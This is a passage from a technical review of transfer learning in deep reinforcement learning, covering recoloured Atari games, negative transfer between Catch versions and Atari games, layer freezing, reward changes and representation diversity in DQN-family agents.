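Gamrian and Goldberg also used Road Fighter, a Nintendo driving game whose levels have different backgrounds and road widths. This test does not isolate visual changes, because a narrower road also changes the driving. An agent trained with A2C, a close relative of A3C, scored over 10,000 points on level 1 and zero on each of the other three levels. With translated frames, it scored 5,350, 5,350 and 2,050 on those three levels. Some of the remaining shortfall arose because the translator turned the colourful bonus cars red, so the agent avoided them and missed 1,000 points each time.

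They then recorded five games by the agent with translated frames and trained a *new* network, starting from random weights, to imitate them before it continued with ordinary reinforcement learning. The table gives the number of frames needed to pass 10,000 points:

| Level | With imitation | From scratch |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 38.6 million | 159 million |
| 3 | 21 million | 54.4 million |
| 4 | 13.4 million | 111 million |

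The new network inherited none of the old weights, only examples of the old agent's play, and it still learned between about two and a half and eight times as fast. The Rainbow experiments could not separate the benefit of a good representation from that of better data, but Road Fighter shows that good examples of play can be enough by themselves. (Imitation is a more direct use of those examples than a DQN makes of its replay buffer, so the gain for a DQN would probably be smaller.)

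### Recoloured games and the DQN family

HackAtari is a collection of altered Atari games that Delfosse and colleagues released in 2024. It has since grown from 50 variations to more than 224. Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025) used it in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* to test trained agents on altered games without fine-tuning. Four of the agents belong to the DQN family: DQN, C51 (which predicts a distribution of returns), i-DQN (which learns a chain of Q-functions, each serving as the target for the next) and M-DQN (which adds a bonus that keeps the policy from becoming too deterministic). All had trained for 200 million frames on the original games.

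The table shows five colour changes. Each entry gives the score on the original game and then on the recoloured one, averaged over the middle half of the results to reduce the effect of outliers. No C51 agent was available for River Raid.

| Game and change | DQN | C51 | i-DQN | M-DQN | Random play on the variant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway, black cars | 27 → 10 | 32 → 18 | 33 → 26 | 34 → 25 | 0 |
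| Breakout, red bricks | 123 → 144 | 41 → 23 | 259 → 103 | 284 → 261 | 1 |
| Breakout, red paddle and ball | 123 → 4 | 41 → 2 | 259 → 8 | 284 → 15 | 1 |
| Boxing, red player | 92 → −2 | 77 → −7 | 96 → −2 | 95 → −2 | 1 |
| River Raid, new colours | 14,030 → 439 | – | 11,251 → 379 | 15,340 → 234 | 1,476 |

Agents in the DQN family can also fail badly when only the picture changes. The size of the drop depends on what is recoloured. In Breakout, a wall of red bricks barely affected DQN and M-DQN, but a red paddle and ball reduced both to a few points. This makes sense because an agent can play well without using the wall's colour much, but it has to keep locating the ball and paddle.

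In the recoloured version of River Raid, the trained agents did much worse than random play. At the start of fine-tuning, the source agent could therefore collect poorer experience than an untrained network would.

Blüml and colleagues also tested agents that receive a list or map of the objects on the screen instead of raw pixels. These agents provide something like the frame-translation control, and colour changes hardly affected them. They were trained separately with PPO, a policy-gradient method outside the DQN family, so the comparison is looser than giving one fixed policy two versions of the same picture, but it supports the same conclusion.

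### How people compare

Blüml and colleagues recruited 160 people online and analysed the results of 128. Each person practised one game for 10 to 15 minutes, played it for another 15, and then played an altered version for 15. The average score rose from 8.4 to 10.3 in Breakout when the paddle and ball turned red, and from −2.8 to −0.9 in Boxing when the player's character turned red.

People's scores clearly did not collapse as the agents' did, but the results from these two games are weak evidence that human skill is robust. The players were beginners with little skill to lose, and their Boxing scores were slightly below random play on both versions. They also always played the altered version last, when they had had more practice.

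Freeway is a better comparison. In the smaller 2024 study by Delfosse and colleagues, human players (at least three) averaged 21.7 crossings with ordinary cars and 29.3 with black ones. PPO agents trained on the ordinary game fell from 31.4 to 24.6 when the cars were black.

The same study trained PPO directly on the black cars for 10 million frames, and the agent reached 32.7 crossings. The recoloured game is therefore no harder to learn than the original, and the lost crossings must come from what the first agent had learned. C51 also improved steadily when it trained on black cars from the start. There are no such runs for the other recoloured games in the table.

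### Easier games that agents fail

Many HackAtari variants make a game easier while keeping its scoring rules. These variants change the dynamics, so they are not purely visual, but they help show what the agents had learned to look at.

| Game and change | DQN | C51 | i-DQN | M-DQN | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway, all cars stopped | 27 → 0 | 32 → 0 | 33 → 0 | 34 → 0.4 | 18 → 36 |
| Pong, lazy opponent | 19 → −15 | 5 → −13 | 19 → −18 | 20 → −16 | −15 → −12 |
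| Kangaroo, no dangers | 9,669 → 19 | 7,456 → 6 | 14,269 → 15 | 13,588 → 81 | 460 → 2,431 |

In ordinary Pong, the opponent's paddle follows the ball, so its position is nearly as useful to an agent as the ball's. The lazy opponent stands still after returning the ball, which removes this clue without making the ball harder to see. The agents' collapse in performance suggests that they had been relying on the opponent's position. A PPO agent trained directly on the lazy opponent scored 18.1, so the variant can be learned.

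Agents' failures on the Kangaroo variant without monkeys or coconuts have more to do with reward than their failures on recoloured games do, even though the scoring rules are the same. Blüml and colleagues count a variant as a simplification if people do at least as well on it, and people did far better on this one. But in the 2024 study, PPO scored zero on it even when it trained on nothing else. Without monkeys to punch, an agent has to travel a long way before it earns any reward. In the ordinary game, according to Delfosse and colleagues, punching monkeys earns 4.5 times as much as rescuing the joey, the intended goal. Agents trained on the ordinary game had learned to collect points that this variant doesn't offer.

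All of these are zero-shot scores, so they do not amount to negative transfer.

### The missing experiment

There seems to be no published study that fine-tunes a DQN-family agent on Atari variants differing only in appearance. Work that comes close always changes something else:

- The game modes that Farebrother and colleagues used generally alter the dynamics too.
- Rainbow did benefit from pretraining when Breakout's bricks became invisible, but that variant also requires memory.
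- Sabatelli and Geurts tried noisy and mirrored versions of Catch, which is a far simpler game than anything on the Atari.
- Delfosse and colleagues trained C51 on Freeway with stopped cars for 7 million steps and then on the normal game for 3 million. It learned to cross, whereas C51 trained only on the normal game, with the same settings, did not. This is positive transfer, but from a change in dynamics.

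The experiment would be fairly easy to run, because trained DQN agents are publicly available and HackAtari's colour changes add almost nothing to the running time. Someone could fine-tune a trained DQN on Breakout with a red paddle and ball and compare it with one trained on that version from scratch. If the fine-tuned agent learned more slowly, visual unfamiliarity would become a plausible cause of the negative transfer that Farebrother and colleagues found. If it quickly recovered its old score, the failure in Gamrian and Goldberg's experiment might be due more to A3C, or to the particular shapes they drew, than to visual change in general.

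## Transfer between games, between versions of Catch, and from a task to itself

Sabatelli and Geurts tested whether fine-tuning can go badly even when the source and target tasks are the same. They took a DQN that had mastered a small game called Catch, replaced its last layer with random weights and trained it on the same game again. It ended up catching fewer balls than a network trained from scratch.

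Before this test, they tried transfer between different Atari games, where poor results are easy to excuse, and then between four versions of Catch.

### Ninety pairs of Atari games

The Atari experiment used two algorithms, Double DQN and DQV (deep quality-value learning). DQV trains one network to predict Q-values and another to predict V(s), the expected return from state s under the current policy. Both networks learn from the target R + γV(s′), so DQV never takes the maximum of several noisy Q-values. In *Approximating two value functions instead of one*, Sabatelli, Louppe and colleagues (2019) found that DQV learned faster than DQN and Double DQN.

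For each algorithm, Sabatelli and Geurts took agents that had each been trained on one of ten games and transferred each agent to the other nine, for 90 pairs of source and target games. They gave each network a randomly initialized last layer and trained all its layers on the new game. They then compared it with an agent trained from scratch, using the area ratio r, which is meant to be positive when pretraining helps.

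With DQV, r is negative for 62 of the 90 pairs, and the median is −0.13. With Double DQN, it is negative for 55, but the median is only −0.02 and most values are within 0.1 of zero. The table shows the results by target game. A dash means the game was not in that algorithm's set.

| Target game | DQV, median r | DQV, sources with r > 0 | Double DQN, median r | Double DQN, sources with r > 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
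| Bank Heist | −0.76 | 0 of 9 | −0.19 | 0 of 9 |
| Boxing | −0.08 | 1 | 0.04 | 6 |
| Crazy Climber | −0.25 | 1 | −0.12 | 0 |
| Enduro | −0.45 | 0 | −0.01 | 3 |
| Fishing Derby | 0.52 | 9 | 0.00 | 5 |
| Frostbite | 0.16 | 6 | – | – |
| Gopher | – | – | 0.03 | 8 |
| Ice Hockey | – | – | 0.00 | 6 |
| James Bond | 0.40 | 7 | −0.06 | 3 |
| Ms. Pacman | −0.08 | 4 | −0.02 | 1 |
| Pong | −1.24 | 0 | −1.58 | 3 |
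| Zaxxon | −1.00 | 0 | – | – |

On Zaxxon, five of the nine DQV agents have an r between −0.997 and −1. Random play earns about 33 points and a trained DQV agent about 11,000, so these five agents seem to have learned almost nothing. On Crazy Climber, three agents have an r of −1, though even random play earns more than 10,000 points. Unless those runs failed for some technical reason, the three agents learned to play worse than random.

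Visual similarity didn't help much. Sabatelli and Geurts included Ms. Pacman and Bank Heist because both are maze games. With DQV, r was −0.089 from Bank Heist to Ms. Pacman and −0.985 in the other direction.

The matrix has one number per pair and no measure of spread, so the small values mean little. *Task-Induced Representational Invariances Depend on Learning Objective in Deep RL* (2026) reports somewhat more encouraging results for transfer between games. DQN gained slightly when it moved from Pong or Space Invaders to Breakout after 10 million steps of source training, but it lost about 6 points when it moved from Space Invaders to Pong.

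### Games with negative scores

Sabatelli and Geurts give Boxing and Fishing Derby as their example of asymmetric transfer. With DQV, r is 0.552 from Boxing to Fishing Derby and −0.893 in the other direction, but the positive value probably reflects a loss in performance.

The area ratio has the wrong sign when the agent trained from scratch has a negative area, a problem Sabatelli and Geurts don't mention. In his doctoral thesis, *Contributions to Deep Transfer Learning* (2022), Sabatelli adds only that he approximated the areas with the trapezoidal rule. Taylor and Stone had warned in *Transfer Learning for Reinforcement Learning Domains* (2009) that adding a constant to every episode's score changes the ratio, which makes it a poor choice for comparing games.

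Sabatelli and Geurts almost certainly did not shift all the scores above zero before computing the areas. In the matrix, r is below −1 for both Pong (−3.083) and Boxing (−1.179), which is possible only if some scores are negative. They are unlikely to have shifted the scores for other games and left these two alone.

The effect on the results depends on the game:

- **Pong.** The DQV numbers are probably right. According to *Deep Quality-Value (DQV) Learning* (2018), DQV solves Pong in fewer than 400 episodes, and the training curves in Sabatelli's thesis run to about 1,500. The scratch agent therefore spends most of its training near the maximum of 21, which makes its area positive. An r of −3.083 would then mean, for example, that the scratch agent averaged +8 and the pretrained one about −17. Double DQN takes more than twice as long to solve the game, so the sign of its area is less certain.
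- **Ice Hockey.** Random play scores −11.2 and a trained Double DQN agent −2.4, so the scratch area must be negative and every sign in the column is reversed. This hardly matters because all the values are close to zero.
- **Fishing Derby.** Random play scores −91.7 and a trained DQV agent 1.12. A curve that climbs from one to the other has a negative area. An r of 0.552 would then mean that the pretrained agent's area was 55% further below zero than the scratch agent's.

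Fishing Derby was the only game on which every source appeared to help DQV. With the sign corrected, every source hurt, and the number of pairs with positive transfer falls from 28 to 19. Sabatelli and Geurts suggest that something in the game's dynamics makes it unusually receptive to transfer, but there may be nothing to explain. (This is an inference from scores published elsewhere, and the learning curves for Fishing Derby would settle it.)

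Transfer is still asymmetric after the correction, though not in the paper's example. DQV's r is 0.729 from Bank Heist to Frostbite and −0.933 from Frostbite to Bank Heist, and neither game has negative scores.

### Four versions of Catch

Atari games differ in so many ways that a failure to transfer between them is hard to interpret. Catch is much simpler. A ball falls down a grid of 21 by 21 cells, sometimes bouncing off the walls, and the agent moves a paddle left or right along the bottom. The agent earns 1 point for catching the ball and 0 for missing it. Each episode lasts about 20 steps and ends when the ball is caught or missed.

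Sabatelli and Geurts made four versions with the same reward:

- **Default.** The paddle is five cells wide, and everything except the paddle and ball is blank.
- **Small paddle.** The paddle is two cells wide, so the agent has to be more precise.
- **Noisy.** The cells around the paddle and ball take random values, which makes both hard to find.
- **Mirrored.** The picture is upside down, so the ball appears to rise towards a paddle at the top.

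The noisy and mirrored versions change only the picture. The agent here was an ordinary DQN with two convolutional layers. When trained from scratch, it caught about 90% of balls with the small paddle and nearly all of them in the other three versions.

Sabatelli and Geurts expected every transfer to help, since the versions are so alike. Failing that, they expected the two hardest versions, small paddle and noisy, to be good sources, because harder source tasks tend to transfer better in image classification. They again replaced the last layer and trained the whole network. All 12 values of r were negative:

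| Source | To default | To small paddle | To noisy | To mirrored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default | – | −0.026 | −0.486 | −0.479 |
| Small paddle | −0.160 | – | −0.121 | −0.248 |
| Noisy | −0.406 | −0.313 | – | −0.465 |
| Mirrored | −0.016 | −0.240 | −0.179 | – |

Catch scores are never negative, so the signs of the transfer results can be trusted. The agent that moved from the small paddle to the default one learned faster than the agent trained from scratch for about the first 25 epochs, but then got worse and barely caught up with it by the end. The agent that moved from default to mirrored hardly improved.

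The individual numbers are less reliable than the overall pattern. Default and mirrored Catch are the same game upside down, and a network with random weights is essentially unbiased between up and down, so transfer should work about equally well in both directions. But r is −0.479 one way and −0.016 the other. That gap must be mostly chance, perhaps because one source network happened to be a better starting point. The table therefore doesn't justify concluding that any version is a better source than another. The losses in all 12 comparisons are harder to attribute to chance, even though the comparisons share four source networks and four baselines.

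Gamrian and Goldberg found that a purely visual change to Breakout can make fine-tuning worse than training from scratch for A3C. These results extend that finding to a DQN, at least on a very small game.

### From a game to itself

In the self-transfer experiment, the source and target were the same version of Catch. Sabatelli and Geurts replaced the last layer as before, then trained only the new layer in one condition and every layer in the other.

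| Version | r, only the last layer trained | r, every layer trained |
|---|---|---|
| Default | 0.050 | 0.017 |
| Small paddle | 0.141 | −0.218 |
| Noisy | 0.674 | 0.393 |
| Mirrored | 0.059 | −0.236 |

With the earlier layers frozen, the agent recovered its skill almost at once in all four versions. The small values of r in the first column are misleading, because the scratch agent learned the easier versions so quickly that there was little left to gain. An r of 0.050 on the default version means the scratch agent's area was about 95% of the pretrained agent's.

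When every layer was free to change, the agent also improved quickly at first, but it always finished below the scratch agent. On the default version it caught about 95% of balls. On the noisy version it caught only about 80%, despite an r of 0.393, because its early lead outweighed its poor finish. Training with the small paddle and on the mirrored version was very unstable. (The default and mirrored versions again provide a check on noise. Their values agree closely in the first column and differ by 0.25 in the second, where chance should be the only difference.)

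This result bears on whether an agent's skill is tied to its reward. Fine-tuning did harm even though the reward, dynamics and picture were unchanged, and the frozen network showed that the representation was good enough for near-perfect play. Negative transfer on a new game mode could therefore occur even if the representation fits the new task perfectly, so it isn't enough to show that the representation was too specific to the old reward or to any other feature of the old game.

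An earlier experiment also found that a new last layer is fairly easy to train on frozen features. *Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning through Transfer and Architectural Priors* (2018) first trained a Double DQN agent for 100,000 steps in a simplified environment. It then reset the Q-value layer and froze everything else, and the agent regained its original reward in about 10,000 steps.

### How a random head could damage good features

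Sabatelli and Geurts argue that a deep Q-network has to both extract useful features from the image and estimate values from them, and that the parts responsible for these tasks have to develop together. In their view, a pretrained body and a randomly initialized value head are too poorly matched to do so.

They don't describe the mechanism in detail, but the mathematics of gradient descent suggests one. The head computes each Q-value by multiplying the numbers in the representation φ(s) by a set of weights w for that action and adding up the results:

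Q(s, a) = w · φ(s)

If the target is higher than this prediction by δ, gradient descent with step size α changes the head's weights by αδφ(s) and pushes the representation by αδw. The direction of that push depends on the head's weights w, so if those weights are random, the direction is random too.

For example, let the representation be (1, 0.5), with both numbers correct, and let the random head have weights (0.2, −0.4). The predicted Q-value is 0.2 − 0.2 = 0. If the target is 1, then δ is 1, and a step size of 0.1 changes the head to (0.3, −0.35), which is an improvement. But the same step also pushes the representation towards (1.02, 0.46), lowering the second number only because its random weight in the head happened to be negative. Early in fine-tuning, the errors are large and the head's weights are mostly random, so many such steps could damage a good representation before the head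 has learned to use it.

Freezing the earlier layers prevents this. Training the head first and the other layers afterwards should also prevent most of it, because by then the errors are small and the head's weights are no longer random. *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (2022) reports that, in supervised learning, full fine-tuning with a random head distorted good pretrained features, and training the head first gave better accuracy.

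The parallel is inexact. In the supervised case, full fine-tuning lost accuracy only on data that differed substantially from its training data, and still did well on similar data, whereas the Catch agents did badly on the very game they were training on. A reinforcement learner's data change as it improves, so its early updates come from very different play, but it isn't obvious that this is enough to explain the difference.

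This explanation is also incomplete, because a scratch agent starts with both a random head and random features. At worst, a random head could reduce a good representation to a useless one, which is what the scratch agent starts with. The fine-tuned agents finished below the scratch agents, so something else must have made their weights harder to train than random ones. For example, source training might leave some weights very large or some units unresponsive to any input. Sabatelli and Geurts suggest that the pretrained layers are too biased towards the source task, but in self-transfer the source and target tasks are the same.

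### The hybrid network

To test their account, Sabatelli and Geurts built a hybrid of two networks from the self-transfer experiment. Its head came from the agent that played well after training only its last layer, and its earlier layers came from the agent that played badly after training all its layers. They then trained the whole hybrid on the same version of Catch.

Its score rose, fell and then rose steadily. Sabatelli and Geurts attribute the first rise to the well-trained head, the fall to the poor features and the recovery to the two parts becoming synchronised.

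The hybrid's recovery suggests that the head mattered. Its earlier layers had already been through two full rounds of training, so if long training had made them permanently hard to retrain, they should have done even worse in a third. Instead, they learned stably. But the badly fine-tuned agent might also have recovered if it had trained for longer with its own head, and Sabatelli and Geurts don't report that comparison.

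The hybrid is also a rather indirect test, because it starts with features that are already damaged. A more direct test would start with the agent that has the original features and the newly trained head and plays almost perfectly, then unfreeze all its weights and continue training. If the random head caused the damage, this agent should keep playing well, so a decline would mean there was another cause.

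At least three other causes are possible:

- **Learning rate.** A step size that suits random weights may be too large for a network that is already nearly right. Rusu and colleagues, who mostly found positive transfer, tuned the learning rate for each variant.
- **An emptied replay buffer.** The Catch agents began training once the buffer held 5,000 entries, out of a capacity of 400,000. If fine-tuning also began with an empty buffer, the network was soon making updates from a small and unrepresentative sample, and might have fitted it at the expense of what it knew.
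- **Exploration.** In the Catch runs, ε started at 1 and fell gradually to 0.1. If the same schedule applied to fine-tuning, the first data came from random play, however good the source agent was.

If the frozen agents used the same settings, large steps, narrow data and random play can't be the whole explanation, since those agents recovered quickly. But these factors would produce the same contrast between frozen and trainable layers as a random head would, because bad updates can't overwrite a frozen representation. An experiment could separate them from the effect of a random head by keeping the old head, emptying the buffer and restarting ε at 1. Any loss of skill would then have another cause.

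Copying every layer, including the output head, worked well for Rusu and colleagues but not for Gamrian and Goldberg, whose agents had learned features that no longer suited the images on screen.

An old head can also hold Q-values for the wrong policy. *Do You Really Need to Pretrain Q-Functions for Online RL Fine-Tuning?* (2026) studies agents that learn Q-values from recorded data and then continue by trial and error. The pretrained Q-values gave no advantage, because they described the policy that produced the recordings rather than the better policy that fine-tuning was moving towards. A DQN returning to its own game should have less of this problem, since its Q-values already describe its own policy.

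### Layer transplants on Berzerk, Krull and River Raid

Sabatelli and Geurts conclude that deep Q-networks are "barely" transferable. Tyo and Lipton (2020), in *How Transferable Are the Representations Learned by Deep Q Agents?*, had found more varied results, which seem to contradict the Catch experiments. In their tests, fine-tuning generally worked better than freezing.

Tyo and Lipton used Rainbow on Berzerk and Krull, two fairly similar Atari games, and on River Raid, which is different. They trained a parent network on each game until it matched the best published score, then copied its first two or first four layers (out of five) into a child network and gave the remaining layers random weights. The child trained on one of the three games, including the parent's own, with the copied layers either frozen or free to change. Three parents, three target games, two depths, two training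 methods and three runs of each combination make 108 child runs. Tyo and Lipton count 111 trials, presumably including the three parents.

The outcome depended mainly on the target game:

- **Berzerk.** Pretraining made almost no difference when the copied layers could change. With four layers frozen, agents from the other two games finished below the scratch agent.
- **Krull.** Every fine-tuned agent learned much faster than the scratch agent and reached a higher score, whichever game its layers came from.
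- **River Raid.** With four layers frozen, no agent learned a useful policy. Fine-tuning was less harmful, but the scratch agent still learned faster and finished higher than every child. (Tyo and Lipton also write that only two of the six fine-tuned groups showed negative transfer, which is hard to reconcile with this.)

They conclude that learning a good representation can be most of the difficulty in one game and almost none in another. They also tentatively suggest that transfer from simpler games to more complex ones may work better than the reverse. The Catch results give this little support, because transfer from the default version to any harder one never helped.

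Most of the apparent conflict comes from the choice of comparison. On River Raid, fine-tuning beat freezing but did not beat training from scratch. When an agent moves to a different game, its frozen layers may lack features that the new game requires, so it makes sense that letting them change would help. Sabatelli and Geurts froze layers only in self-transfer, where the old features were certain to be sufficient, and not in transfer between games or versions of Catch.

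That leaves the self-transfer results, where the two studies did run nearly the same experiment. The table compares each agent with one trained from scratch, using Tyo and Lipton's runs with four copied layers:

| Game | Agent | Only the last layer trained | Every layer trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catch, four versions | DQN | recovers almost at once | finishes lower |
| Berzerk | Rainbow | no better | about the same |
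| Krull | Rainbow | faster and higher | faster and higher |
| River Raid | Rainbow | learns no useful policy | slower and lower |

The River Raid failure is surprising because the frozen layers came from an expert at the same game, and the expert's own last layer plays well on top of them. But the new last layer has to be learned by trial and error, starting from bad play. In Catch, random movements cover most of the situations that matter within a few hundred balls, while a beginner at River Raid crashes early and sees little of what the expert saw. The expert's features may also be poor at representing the values of the weaker policies that Q-learning has to pass through on the way to a good one. If so, layers that can adapt have an advantage even when the expert's features are good enough for the final policy.

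Krull also differs from Catch in how much an agent can gain from more training. A Catch agent that already catches nearly every ball has almost no room to improve, so more training can raise its final score very little, but it can lower it. Krull's scores have no ceiling within easy reach, and a child that starts with its parent's layers benefits from the parent's training as well as its own. That extra training might partly explain the child's higher final score. Comparing the child with an agent trained from scratch for the parent's and child's combined training time would show how much.

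## Changing only the reward

Almost all the experiments so far kept the reward the same, and fine-tuning still sometimes failed. Testing whether an agent's skill is tied to its reward requires changing only the reward. A few studies come close to this, mostly on small grids rather than Atari games. They raise two separate questions: whether the old Q-values still lead the agent to the right actions, and whether the old representation still contains what the new task requires.

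### A corridor with a moved goal

In this hypothetical example, an agent can step left or right in a corridor of five cells, numbered 1 to 5 from the left. Entering the goal, cell 5, earns 1 point and ends the episode. The discount factor is 0.9. Once the agent has learned the correct Q-values, the goal moves to cell 1.

| Cell | Old value, left | Old value, right | New value, left | New value, right |
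|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.656 | 0.81 | 1 | 0.81 |
| 3 | 0.729 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.729 |
| 4 | 0.81 | 1 | 0.81 | 0.656 |

In the middle cell, the correct new values are the old ones swapped. If the agent acts at random with probability ε = 0.1, half of its random moves go left, so it steps left with probability 0.05. The probability that its first two moves from the middle both go left is 0.05² = 0.0025. For an agent that moves entirely at random, the probability is 0.25, which is a hundred times as high.

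Yet the trained agent's representation, which distinguishes the five cells, is as useful for the new goal as for the old one. Only the values computed from it are wrong, so here it would be best to keep the representation and discard the value head.

Suppose instead that the goal stays in cell 5, but the agent earns its point only after going straight there from the middle five times in a row. The old agent goes straight there with probability 0.95², or about 0.90, and does so five times in a row with probability 0.60, compared with about 0.001 for random play. The old Q-values are too high because most trips now earn nothing, but they still rank moving right above moving left, and the agent acts on that ranking. Old values help when the new reward *agrees* with the old one about which actions are better, and do harm when the two *conflict*.

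The agent can eventually correct even conflicting values. Suppose it keeps its Q-values in a table, with zeros for cell 5 because episodes used to end there. It replaces each value with its target (a step size of 1), never acts at random, and steps left whenever two values tie. It then reaches the new goal on its tenth move, because each move it tries turns out worse than predicted and loses value until the untried moves have higher values. If cell 1 had been a trap in the old task, moving there would have the lowest value, so the agent would never go there and couldn't discover that it had become the goal.

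### Swapping a goal and a trap

Ramaswamy and Senanayake (2024), in *Towards Adapting Reinforcement Learning Agents to New Tasks*, tested almost exactly this case. Their DQN moved around a 3 by 3 grid, with the agent's coordinates as input. A green cell earned 20 points, a red cell lost 20, and entering either ended the episode. Starting from a network with the correct Q-values, they swapped the two rewards and trained it for up to 20,000 more episodes. The outcome depended on how the agent chose its actions while retraining:

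| Actions during retraining | Success on the swapped task |
|---|---|
| Highest Q-value only | 0% |
| An expert's moves only | 0% |
| Random only | 100% after 9,390 episodes |
| Highest Q-value and random, alternating | 100% after 4,670 episodes |
| Highest Q-value and expert, alternating | 100% after 1,590 episodes |

The agent that always followed the old values never succeeded, probably because they rank a move into the red cell far below most others. When the agent also made random moves, it entered the red cell often enough to correct the values. Always taking the highest Q-value can work when training from scratch, since an untrained network that did so reached 86% success on the original task within 20,000 episodes.

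This comparison is suggestive, but it doesn't measure negative transfer, because Ramaswamy and Senanayake did not train a network from scratch on the swapped task. The episode counts are also likely to be noisy. Alternating between random and expert moves took 11,780 episodes, more than random moves alone, for no obvious reason.

The second experiment used a reward that mostly matched the old one. A simulated car had to cross a lane of traffic, at first only through gaps of at least 80 pixels and later only through gaps of at least 120. The two rules conflict only for gaps between those sizes. The original DQN needed 1.5 million episodes to pass 75% success, but when retrained under the stricter rule, it passed 90% almost immediately.

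Retraining was fast partly because an expert supplied demonstrations, as it had during the original training. It also helped that the network's inputs already included a flag for gaps of at least 120 pixels, so the network mainly had to switch from one flag to another. Again, no network was trained from scratch for comparison.

### Catch with a rarer reward

Sabatelli and Geurts do compare transfer with training from scratch when the new reward agrees with the original. All 12 of their transfers between versions of Catch had been negative. To find out why transfer sometimes succeeds on Atari, they made a fifth version, Catch-v4, which is the default game except that the agent earns a point only for catching five balls in a row. An agent trained from scratch never improved on Catch-v4, but one that had first learned default Catch did learn it.

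A rough calculation shows why the scratch agent had so little to learn from. The paddle covers 5 of the 21 columns, so a badly placed paddle catches perhaps one ball in four. Five catches in a row would then happen about once in 1,300 attempts. An agent that catches 95% of balls catches five in a row 77% of the time.

This assumes that the source agent could still play when training on Catch-v4 began. In their other transfers between versions, Sabatelli and Geurts replaced the last layer with random weights, but they don't say in their account of this experiment whether they did so again. If they did, the agent would have started with good features but played poorly, at first scoring about as rarely as an untrained agent. Its success would then be due to the features alone. If they kept the old layer, the old Q-values probably explain most of its success.

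They attribute the result to the target game rather than the learned features, since some games are more receptive to transfer. That seems right but incomplete. When reward is so rare that an agent trained from scratch never finds it, even a somewhat damaged source agent has a large advantage.

### A maze with 173 possible goals

An experiment that tests whether a representation is still useful after the reward changes has to remove the values learned under the old reward. *Investigating the Properties of Neural Network Representations in Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Miahi and colleagues, 2022) did this on a scale that would hardly be feasible with Atari.

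Their DQN moved through a maze on a 15 by 15 grid. It earned 1 point for reaching the goal and nothing otherwise, with a discount factor of 0.99. The input picture showed the agent's position but not the goal. Moving the goal therefore left the picture and the walls as they were, and changed only the reward and the place where the episode ended. (The second change is strictly one of dynamics, but it affects only the old and new goal cells.)

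The experiment had two stages:

1. A DQN learned to reach one goal. As soon as it had finished 100 episodes in a row within the limit of 100 steps, Wang and colleagues saved its representation, which consisted of two convolutional layers and one fully connected layer.
2. They froze this representation and gave it a new value function with random weights, consisting of two hidden layers of 64 units and an output layer. The new value function then trained for 100,000 steps on each of the 173 possible goals, including the original one.

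The baseline was a whole network trained from scratch on the same goal. Wang and colleagues tuned the learning rate for both kinds of agent.

They compared two kinds of unit in the last layer of the representation. A *ReLU* unit, the standard kind, outputs its input if positive and zero otherwise. The *fuzzy tiling activation* (FTA) divides the range from −2 to 2 into 20 bins and gives each bin its own output. An input activates the outputs for its own bin and nearby bins, and the rest stay at zero. FTA therefore turns 32 numbers into 640 features, most of them inactive at any moment.

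Some networks also trained on an *auxiliary task*, an extra prediction made from the same representation. The eight tasks included reconstructing the picture, predicting the next reward and predicting the agent's coordinates. The most relevant task here was learning Q-values for five imaginary goals, one at the centre and four at the corners. Five runs of every combination produced 150 representations and 25,950 pairings of a representation with a goal.

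Wang and colleagues published the scores as graphs, but the direction of each difference is clear. Each row compares a frozen representation with an agent trained from scratch with the same kind of unit.

| Frozen representation | Goals near the old one | Distant goals | Average over 173 goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | mostly better than scratch | much worse | worse |
| ReLU, trained with five extra goals | better | no gain | better |
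| FTA | better | better | better |

Wang and colleagues judged how near two goals were by the routes through the maze. For each goal, they calculated how often the best policy would visit each cell, and they called two goals similar if these visits overlapped heavily. On the most similar goals, ReLU representations did even better than FTA ones. On the least similar goals, ReLU representations did nearly as badly as a value function that worked directly from the pixels, with no representation layers.

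The ReLU failures must come from the representation, which had evidently become specialised to the old goal, because Wang and colleagues had discarded the old Q-values, and the picture and walls stayed the same. This is the best evidence in the DQN literature that training on one reward can make the earlier layers less useful for another.

The FTA results show that this specialisation is avoidable. FTA networks trained on the same single reward, with or without auxiliary tasks, learned representations that transferred almost equally well to near and distant goals. The baseline was also harder to beat, because FTA agents learned faster from scratch.

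The larger number of features does not explain this result. A value function with 640 inputs has 40,960 weights in its first layer, compared with 2,048 for one with 32 inputs, so Wang and colleagues also tested ReLU networks with 640 features. These did somewhat better than the small ReLU networks, but on distant goals they too did worse than training from scratch.

### What a representation can lose

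A network can perform a task perfectly without distinguishing states that it would need to tell apart in a different task. For example, suppose an open room eight cells wide has a goal in the bottom right corner. Cell A is one column left of the goal and three rows up, and cell B is three columns left and one row up. Both are four moves from the goal, and moving right or down is equally good from either, so each of the four actions has the same Q-value in both cells. A network could therefore represent A and B identically without performing any worse. If the goal moves to the bottom left corner, A is nine moves away and B only five, so the network has to distinguish them, but it may have discarded the information it needs to do so.

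Wang and colleagues measured something close to this, which they call *diversity*. For every pair of states, they compared the difference in value with the distance between the two representations, after scaling both so that the largest was 1:

diversity = 1 − average of min( value difference / (representation distance + 0.01), 1 )

If two states have equal values but very different representations, the ratio is zero and diversity rises. If the representation separates states only as much as their values differ, the ratio is close to 1, and the representation is specialised to that value function.

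The least diverse FTA representation was more diverse than the most diverse ReLU one. Among ReLU representations, low diversity was also correlated with poor transfer. This fits the idea that a network can become too specialised to its reward, but it doesn't establish the cause. Diversity rose and fell closely with how smoothly values varied across the representation, so it's unclear from these data which of the two matters. Within the FTA group, however, the three best representations were among the least diverse.

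Sparsity can limit interference between states, but it does not seem to explain FTA's success. If the value function is a weighted sum of features, correcting the value of state s₁ by an error δ with step size α changes the value of s₂ by αδ φ(s₁)·φ(s₂), where φ(s) is the representation of state s. This product is zero when the two states share no active features, so updating the value of one does not change the value of the other. However, the sparsest representations in the study used ReLU units, and their sparsity had no clear relationship with transfer. The best FTA representations were relatively dense for their type.

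A representation can also keep the necessary information in a form that is hard to use. When Wang and colleagues replaced the new value function's hidden layers with a single linear layer, no representation of any kind beat training from scratch. The corridor shows how this could happen. In cells 2, 3 and 4, the best old values are 0.81, 0.9 and 1, and the best new ones are 1, 0.9 and 0.81. The new value is always 0.81 divided by the old one. A network whose only feature was the old value would therefore still have all the information it needed, but a linear layer can't divide. (Over three cells, a straight line is a good approximation. Over fifty it would be a very bad one.)

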